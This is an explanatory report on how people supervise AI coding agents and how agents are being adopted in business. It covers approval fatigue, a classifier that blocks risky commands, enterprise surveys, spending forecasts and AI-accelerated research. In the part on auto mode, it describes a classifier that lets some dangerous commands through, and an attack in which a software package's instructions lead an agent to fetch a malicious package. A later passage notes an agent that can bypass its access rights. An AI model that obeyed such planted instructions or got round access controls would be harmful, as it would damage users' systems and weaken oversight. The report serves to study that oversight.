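Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing too many. Six months after the February study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan comes up once and describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth that day and show only a line of code.

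Reading a command before approving it may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Anthropic's August report also describes a direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers took part in what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers at work may refuse more often. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline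 within a session, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

The test measured whether people stop a harmful action, but they also have to notice when finished work is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 participants, who each used an agent to write short Python functions. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

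Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which counts against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have better instincts for when to step in. Participants who found a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Interruption counts, the main sign of active supervision in the February data, would not capture any of that reading or thinking.

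A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest why more reliable agents could be harder to supervise, since each success gives people less reason to check the next result closely.

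The evidence partly supports Anthropic's reading. Approving every action works badly, and experienced users can still redirect an agent, but there is much less evidence that they catch its mistakes.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The February figures come from before this change, when automatic approval usually meant no check at all.

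The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from differences in the users and their tasks.

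In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. An 89% block rate still lets 11% through. He also describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. This would be hard for any such classifier to stop because each step looks like normal programming. He recommends keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

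Auto mode also does nothing to prevent wrong results. Writing a function that miscalculates a bill destroys nothing and affects only the project, so it isn't something the classifier is meant to block. The person who used to approve commands can now review the finished code instead, but only if their employer gives them time. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that get past review, and 11 preferred to check in at milestones.

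### Who can direct a coding agent

The later Anthropic study, published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

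Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. A session was a "verified success" if the user appeared to achieve their goal and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. The results below compare similar kinds of work.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
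|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

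These results fit Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that skill in the work helps more than practice with agents. But the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A smooth session may therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code, so a verified success might still contain the kind of hidden defect that laboratory participants missed.

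### Over 90% of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's own engineers use Claude more heavily than most users do. The company disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average.

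The share of code an agent writes is much larger than the share of work it leads. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request, still under human supervision. Also, 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software.

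Engineers now produce so much code that thorough human review is nearly impossible. An engineer who spent all day reading code, ten times as fast as engineers produced it in 2024, would get through about 22% of their own current output. Tests and other software have to check most of the rest, or it goes unchecked. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August, so people can't realistically watch each one either.

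### One company's data

Nearly all the large numbers here come from Anthropic, which sells the product, chose what to measure and used its own model to classify the results. Outsiders can't inspect the transcripts. Some findings, such as the 97% approval rate, are unflattering, but that figure also supported a change Anthropic wanted to make. Users of other companies' agents may behave differently. Both usage studies also provide little information about Claude Code sessions that run without a person present. The June study excluded these sessions, although Anthropic says they make up a substantial share of activity. Supervision is likely to be weakest in them. The independent studies are far smaller and rely on volunteers, but their results match Anthropic's finding that repeated approval becomes a habit, which makes that finding the most secure.

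### Why other work may not follow

Coding suited agents unusually well. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version, and restore that version if the new one is worse. Colleagues can review a change before customers see it. Most early users could also have done the work themselves. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, so trust could grow more slowly.

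Even in coding, these protections are weaker than they look. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers that they sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the laboratory study, however, the supplied checks caught none of the hidden defects. Some damage is also permanent, because a file can't be restored if nobody saved a version of it. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file problems.

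Use of Claude Code is also shifting away from the work that is easiest to supervise. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which can affect live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Reports are harder to check than code fixes because they have no test suite, and people who need an agent to write them may not be able to spot the errors.

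The refund agent has even less protection against mistakes. The shop can't run a test to check whether a kettle arrived broken, and the customer has no reason to report an overpayment. If the shop adopted the experienced programmer's habit of letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong, it might hear about refunds that were too small but rarely about ones that were too large.

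## Agents in ordinary companies: what surveys and field studies count

Companies that run agents outside programming have mostly kept them to short, fixed sequences of steps with a person at the end. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

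The three headline figures come from different groups. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, which keeps errors from piling up. In 14 of the 20 interviews, or 70%, the team used an unmodified model and steered it with written instructions. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, and 52% used another model to judge it, usually alongside people. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

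### An agent for insurance approvals

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The process runs in a fixed order:

1. The agent looks up what the patient's insurance covers.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary.
3. It identifies risks in the case.
4. A second model scores its confidence in each answer. Low-scoring answers go to an expert, and so does a random sample of the high-scoring ones.
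5. A nurse interprets the result, and a person has the final say.

The agent chooses how to do each of the first three steps, but it can't change their goals or order. Of the 20 teams, 16 used structured workflows like this one. The agent also doesn't need to work quickly. Teams told the researchers that an agent taking five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague who has to fit the task around other duties.

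Checking whether the agent was right is harder. No public test data existed for this work, so the team spent months collecting and labelling cases to build a test set. Once the agent is in use, the team learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

Only one team let its agent explore freely. The agent updates a company's code to run on a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and automated tests check its changes before they go live. By contrast, an agent that diagnoses faults in live software can only read data and write bug reports, and engineers make the repairs.

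Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and industry events, and focused on systems that had reached users. The study therefore shows how working agents are built, but not how many projects fail. The teams used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1, so the typical step limit may have risen since.

### Why adoption figures conflict

For autumn 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG puts adoption of AI agents at large US companies at 62%. The US Census Bureau puts use of AI of any kind at 24.6% of businesses, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the official data. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling agents beyond pilots, compared with 22% from smaller ones.

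| Surveyor | Who answers | What counts | Surveyor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion; 130 to 237 in each of the three rounds before the latest | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents | Sells advice on agents and has its own agent platform |
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes; 200,000 receive each round | Any AI, in any business function, in the past two weeks | None in selling AI |
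| McKinsey | Respondents from large and small organisations worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one business function | Sells AI consulting |

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) found that the share of companies that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, when another 55% were running pilots. In the fourth quarter, the share fell to 26%. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) says that leading companies were "professionalizing" their agents and had adopted stricter definitions of an agent. If so, some of the earlier 42% had counted software that they no longer considered an agent.

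In the third quarter of 2025, 76% of leaders expected people to primarily manage agents over the next two to three years. That share was 27% in the next survey and 57% in the one after that. Changes in who answered probably matter too, since leaders at the same companies are unlikely to have changed their minds twice in six months.

The meaning of deployment also changed. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) put deployment at 54% in early 2026 by adding companies that were scaling or deploying agents (40%), coordinating several agents (9%) or developing multi-agent systems (6%). These shares sum to 55% because of rounding. Companies still developing a system may have nothing in live operation.

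KPMG describes the latest 62% both as companies deploying agents and as those "building, testing, or deploying" them. The broader description would normally include pilots, but deployment and pilots had already added up to 84% in early 2026. Readers therefore can't safely compare the 62% with the earlier 42% or 26%. KPMG also has a commercial reason to present adoption as strong. On the web page for its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), it promotes its alliances with Anthropic and Google Cloud and its investment in a startup that makes agents. It did publish the fall to 26%, although it said the figure understated what leading companies were doing.

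The Census figure is lower partly because a five-person firm counts as much as a company with 50,000 employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that AI use in the surveys up to early October averaged 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The share using agents should be even smaller, because the survey question also covers older technology such as voice recognition.

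The Census series also has a break. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest businesses said yes. By February 2026, under the broader wording, about 30% did. A chart that joined the two figures would show adoption more than doubling in five months. The series may break again because an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the questionnaire from 19 October.

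McKinsey's figure is the best of the three for judging how many companies have moved past trials. In its 2025 survey, 62% of all respondents were at least experimenting with agents, while only 27% of respondents at large companies were scaling them. But a company that uses agents widely in one department counts as scaling them, just like one that uses them widely in ten.

### Letting agents change live systems

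Companies that already have agents disagree about how much human review to keep. The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers whether their organisations let some changes go live based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of those with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it in August 2026, down from 75% in July. The 32% that already allowed it did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

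The August survey had 140 respondents, but about 16% of them had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of roughly 118 people. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members. In August, 53% were final decision-makers on buying AI, up from 44% in July. The larger share of decision-makers doesn't explain the fall, because they were more willing than others to drop human review, and their own figure fell from 88% to 61%.

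The two groups probably differed in other ways, however. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely change software that quickly. Machine Learning Times reported that in an earlier round, about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. Differences between samples could account for much of the rise from two-thirds to 75% and the fall to 56%, so the survey is weak evidence that companies are losing trust in agents.

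In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations run tests before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail. If each release has a 2% chance of such a failure, a company that makes 47 releases a year has a 61% chance of at least one. Still, a company that drops human review relies on the same kind of test that missed these failures.

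### What made projects fail or pay

Early adopters often went wrong in choosing what to automate and how to measure the results. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that ranked highly in Fortune's survey of agent use. The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then found that the count was a poor measure of whether the business was running better. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut back from hundreds of agents to a few with specific expected benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products.

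Other companies may soon repeat Kyndryl's mistake. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 41% of leaders said they would consider rewarding employees for using more tokens, the units of text that models process. Employees could earn that reward by giving agents pointless work.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose where to use agents by looking for processes with high volume, a lot of manual effort and the kind of data that agents handle well. Sales invoices met all three conditions, because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. Over six months, agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company reports significant cost savings and plans to extend the system to other products. It sets specific performance targets for each process that uses agents.

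Adobe used agents to redesign a help desk that serves more than 30,000 employees. Toni Vanwinkle, who co-chairs its AI work, wants to know what a company gains from the time agents save, for example whether it sells faster or wins a client.

These accounts come from executives describing their own companies, which were chosen because they were ahead, and Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents. The reported setbacks are more informative than the successes because the executives had little reason to invent setbacks.

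### Why saved time may not become profit

Most companies report no effect from AI on profit. In McKinsey's August survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called the impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had improved their own productivity.

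Both findings can be true, because saved time adds to profit only if the company uses it. If the shop's agent starts handling half the refunds and the same employees stay on with less to do, the shop's costs rise by the price of the agent. The shop gains only if those employees do other useful work or it can handle more orders without hiring.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Much of that period came before agents were common, so the result reflects earlier AI tools more than agents.

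Companies report more success with AI when survey questions define success loosely. In September, 58% of organisations told KPMG they could show measurable business value from AI, which can include faster decisions. KPMG's global survey in June had asked about return on investment. PPC Land (2026) reports that only 7% of the 2,145 leaders surveyed said their organisation had an established return, and that nearly half of large organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused agent projects because operating costs had begun to exceed the value produced.

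### Which obstacles better models would remove

Better models should prevent many of the mistakes that keep agents on short runs, and companies could then allow longer ones. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer in late 2025. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that should count as returns. It missed one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived.

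They can also work around some bad data. In another task, several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

However, a model cannot recover records that nobody kept, or decide who should be allowed to see the ones that exist. In KPMG's spring survey of banks, 63% named data readiness as a challenge in deploying agents, and 49% named the complexity of the systems. One team in Pan and colleagues' study gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent can still bypass those rights when the ones attached to tools and documents conflict.

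Redesigning work takes time even when the model is good enough. Several teams had to limit what their agents could do because of older software and the security rules around it. Instructions and tests written for one model can stop working with a new one, so one team kept older models running alongside the new ones. The most successful companies McKinsey studied redesigned whole workflows around AI, which requires managers to change people's jobs as well as software.

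The evidence on cost is mixed. The teams interviewed in 2025 considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers. A year later, about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, and only 26% of the companies in KPMG's spring survey had a full, real-time view of those costs. Better models may complete a task in fewer attempts, but companies may give them longer tasks or run more agents at once, so total spending could still rise.

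Accountability depends least on the model. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports that 63% of companies required people to validate agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22% a year earlier, even though models had improved greatly. In Pan and colleagues' survey of developers, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their biggest challenge, and only 3% chose governance. That question had just 29 answers, but it makes sense that developers' concerns differ from executives', because developers have to make the agent work while executives answer for what it does.

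Pan and colleagues think human review may last as a deliberate design choice, but many business leaders expect agents to need less of it. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Giving the insurance agent that much autonomy would require a faster way to find its wrong decisions than waiting until a patient's treatment is delayed.

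## Forecasts of agent adoption for 2030 and 2036

Forecasts of spending on AI agents in 2030 range from $35 billion to about $1 trillion. Forecasters roughly agree on the growth rate, and most of the difference comes from what they count. Spending is a poor guide to the share of work that companies will delegate to agents. That share depends on how fast agents improve and how fast organisations change to use them, and researchers disagree about both.

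### A 24-fold gap for one year

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner made two widely repeated predictions in 2025. In June, it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls (Gartner, 2025). In August, it predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). Both can come true, because a company that cancels its own projects may still receive agents in an update to software it already uses.

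Gartner's spring 2026 forecast put spending on agent software at $206.5 billion for the year, according to Enterprise DNA. That is about 24 times Deloitte's figure of $8.5 billion for the agent market in 2026. Deloitte forecasts a market of $35 billion in 2030, or up to $45 billion if companies become better at coordinating their agents.

The main reason is that Gartner counts agents built into other software, a category that can be broad. For example, Gartner (2026) expects spending on supply chain products "with agentic AI capabilities" to reach $53 billion by 2030, a figure that includes products with AI assistants and simple agents.

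Suppose the shop pays $10,000 a year for customer-service software, and the vendor adds a refund agent in a routine update. The shop pays nothing extra and may never switch the agent on, but a forecaster who counts the whole licence adds $10,000 to agent spending, while one who counts only products sold as agents adds nothing. If the agent features were worth about 4% of the price of such software, counting only that share would close the gap between Gartner and Deloitte.

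Gartner also has a much narrower category for agents that work across several vendors' software. Gartner's figures in the table come from the October 2026 edition, as reported in Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026).

| What the forecast counts | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents built into companies' software (Gartner) | $208.0 billion | $999.5 billion |
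| The market for autonomous agents (Deloitte) | $8.5 billion | $35–45 billion |
| Agents that work across several vendors' software (Gartner) | $0.35 billion | $78.1 billion |

Gartner's figure for built-in agents grows 4.8-fold in four years and Deloitte's grows 4.1-fold to 5.3-fold, so both firms expect growth of roughly 40% to 50% a year. The two forecasts support each other less than these similar rates suggest, because Deloitte averaged seven other firms' market reports instead of making an independent estimate. Its $45 billion case also assumes that companies avoid some of the cancellations Gartner predicts.

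Small differences in growth rates matter more over longer periods. Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026) lists two firms that both put the 2025 market at about $7.4 billion. Fortune Business Insights expects growth of 40.5% a year and a market of $139 billion in 2034, while Precedence Research expects 43.8% and $199 billion.

Even forecasts from the same firm can be hard to compare. In August 2025, Gartner's best case was that agents would drive about 30% of enterprise application revenue in 2035, or over $450 billion. Its October 2026 forecast has spending on built-in agents passing $450 billion in 2028. The gap comes mostly from a difference in what the forecasts measure, rather than from greater optimism. Gartner originally put agents' share of application revenue at 2% in 2025, and now puts that year's spending on built-in agents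 at $88.2 billion. If these figures measured the same thing, companies would have spent $4.4 trillion on applications in 2025, about three times the total that the best case implies for 2035.

Spending on software can also fall as agents do more. Gartner (2026) estimates that agents put up to $234 billion of application spending at risk by 2030, because people have less need to use each system themselves when an agent works across several. If the shop cancels ten employees' licences and buys one agent, it delegates more work and may spend less.

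### The argument for fast adoption

The argument that agents will take over a large share of office work by the early 2030s has three premises:

1. Agents' capabilities keep doubling every few months.
2. AI speeds up AI research, which keeps the doubling going or makes it faster.
3. Companies adopt capable agents quickly.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the best-known version of the first two premises. In it, a fictional company's agents outperform the best human programmers by early 2027 and then take over AI research. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, will exist before 2028.

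METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, supports the first premise. A forum post from earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, found about the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and once it takes up a large part of their computing budgets, they can expand it only about as fast as those budgets grow. The slowdown had not appeared by November, but the reason for expecting one still holds.

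Agents may not need ever longer time horizons to take over large projects. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, dividing up a project and keeping records, while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take a person two months. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours is also far from reliably completing 80-hour tasks.

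Rapid revenue growth supports the third premise, because customers rarely increase spending that quickly on something they don't use. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

But this acceleration could happen without either of the two largest companies growing faster. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of their combined revenue grows. The revenue also includes chatbots, and much of it may come from programmers who use more each month. The revenue growth is good evidence that customers who like agents expand their use quickly, but it doesn't show that agents are spreading to insurance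 offices or refund departments.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence on the second premise comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

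METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This finding covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported it more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

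METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That would be 80 percentage points of a 100% increase if Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, or 24 points of a 30% increase if it is only 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

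The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

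Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. It found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

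Both reports may be accurate, since Anthropic may use agents more effectively for research, or the companies' indexes may measure different abilities. Google's account has become less clear. In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. For now, the evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for acceleration across the industry.

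Acceleration at one company would not necessarily feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of gains is larger than the last.

Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labour nearly useless, since labour has already increased sharply and progress has roughly doubled. But computing power could still become the limit later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but has raised his estimate of the chance of runaway acceleration only moderately. He describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

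### The argument for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect most economic effects to take decades. Developers first have to turn a new method into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to adapt to it. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the beginning of this process.

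They identify three main factors that slow deployment. Where mistakes can seriously harm people, companies need evidence that a system is safe, and collecting it takes time. Organisations also have to redesign jobs and procedures. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged their buildings and work around electricity, which took decades. Finally, courts, regulators and professional bodies need time to decide what is permitted and who is liable.

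Companies' own accounts partly support this. In May, Gartner (2026) reported that organisations had "limited appetite" for using AI to make disruptive changes and preferred small gains in efficiency. In Deloitte's 2025 survey of nearly 550 US business leaders, 45% expected basic automation to produce the return they wanted within three years, but only 12% expected the same of automation combined with agents. The same obstacles slowed the insurance-approval team that spent months labelling cases before it could test its agent.

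Defenders of fast adoption have a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, which is that agents, unlike electric motors, can do some of the redesign themselves. An agent can write the code that connects two old systems or clean up a customer database. An agent that works through the same screens as an employee may need little redesign at all. New companies can also build their operations around agents from the start and take customers from slower ones. The objection is weakest where institutions slow adoption, since a more capable agent still can't make itself legally accountable for a patient's delayed treatment.

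### Coding as a test of both arguments

Agent adoption in coding has been much faster than it would be if the slow view applied equally to all work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A large organisation can evidently change how it works within months.

However, the three brakes mostly didn't apply to Anthropic's engineers. Code is easy to test and undo, and they can adopt a new tool without asking a regulator. They also work for the company that makes the tool. The typical engineer there came to merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

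The slow view is compatible with this test only in a narrower form, in which organisational change is slow mainly where errors are hard to detect, expensive or legally sensitive. By the same reasoning, office work that is easy to check, such as matching invoices to deliveries, should follow coding fairly soon. Freeport-McMoRan's invoice agents are an early example.

### Three S-curves

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. A simple version uses the odds that an agent does a given task. If agents do 10% of eligible tasks, meaning tasks that someone could do entirely through software, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds grows by a constant amount r each year. After t years, the agents' share is

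p = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−rt))

The table starts from 10% in 2026. This figure is an assumption for illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

| Growth in log-odds per year | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.4, with a ceiling of 50% | 18% | 32% | 47% |

Doubling the rate r halves the time agents take to reach any given share of this work. They reach 45% in 2036 if r is 0.2, or in 2031 if r is 0.4.

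The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical forecasts from a panel of AI researchers, economists and other experts. In results published in late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On the same log-odds scale, that implies growth of just under 0.3 a year. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. The work-hours forecast covers AI assistance, which is broader than delegating tasks to agents, and the experts made all these forecasts before the advances of 2026.

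Gartner expects much faster growth in supply chain software, with 60% of the companies that use it adopting agent features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. That implies a rate of about 0.67 a year, but the percentages measure use rather than the share of work delegated. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months implies a rate of at least 7 a year, about nine times that of the fastest curve in the table. An individual company can therefore move extremely fast, but an economy contains many companies that haven't started.

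The share of work that agents do more than doubles by 2031 even on the slowest curve, and rises 4.5-fold on the middle one. If a company's employees can check everything its agents do today, and the time for checking stays the same, they could check only about 22% of the agents' work in 2031 on the middle curve. Employees whose tasks go to agents could do some of the extra checking, but only if the company keeps them to do it. Gartner doesn't expect spending on monitoring tools to make up the difference. Between December 2025 and October 2026, it raised its forecast for built-in agents in 2027 by 2.5% and cut its forecast for tools that monitor and govern AI by 19%, to $1.6 billion.

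### What could set a lower ceiling

The first three curves assume that agents eventually do every eligible task. With a lower ceiling c, the formula becomes

p = c / (1 + (c/0.1 − 1)e^(−rt))

A ceiling of 50% on adoption hardly changes the forecast for the early years. At a growth rate of 0.4, the share in 2028 is 18%, compared with 20% without the ceiling, and today's surveys could not detect so small a difference. By 2036 the difference is 39 percentage points. Several years of fast growth would therefore be poor evidence that adoption will reach nearly 100%.

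The time needed to check an agent's work is one reason for a ceiling on adoption. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes, the agent gets it wrong 20% of the time, and the employee redoes every failure. If checking takes 10 minutes, the employee spends an average of 16 minutes per task and saves 14. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average is 31 minutes, one more than without the agent. Even a perfect agent would then save only five minutes, unless the company trusted it enough to stop checking.

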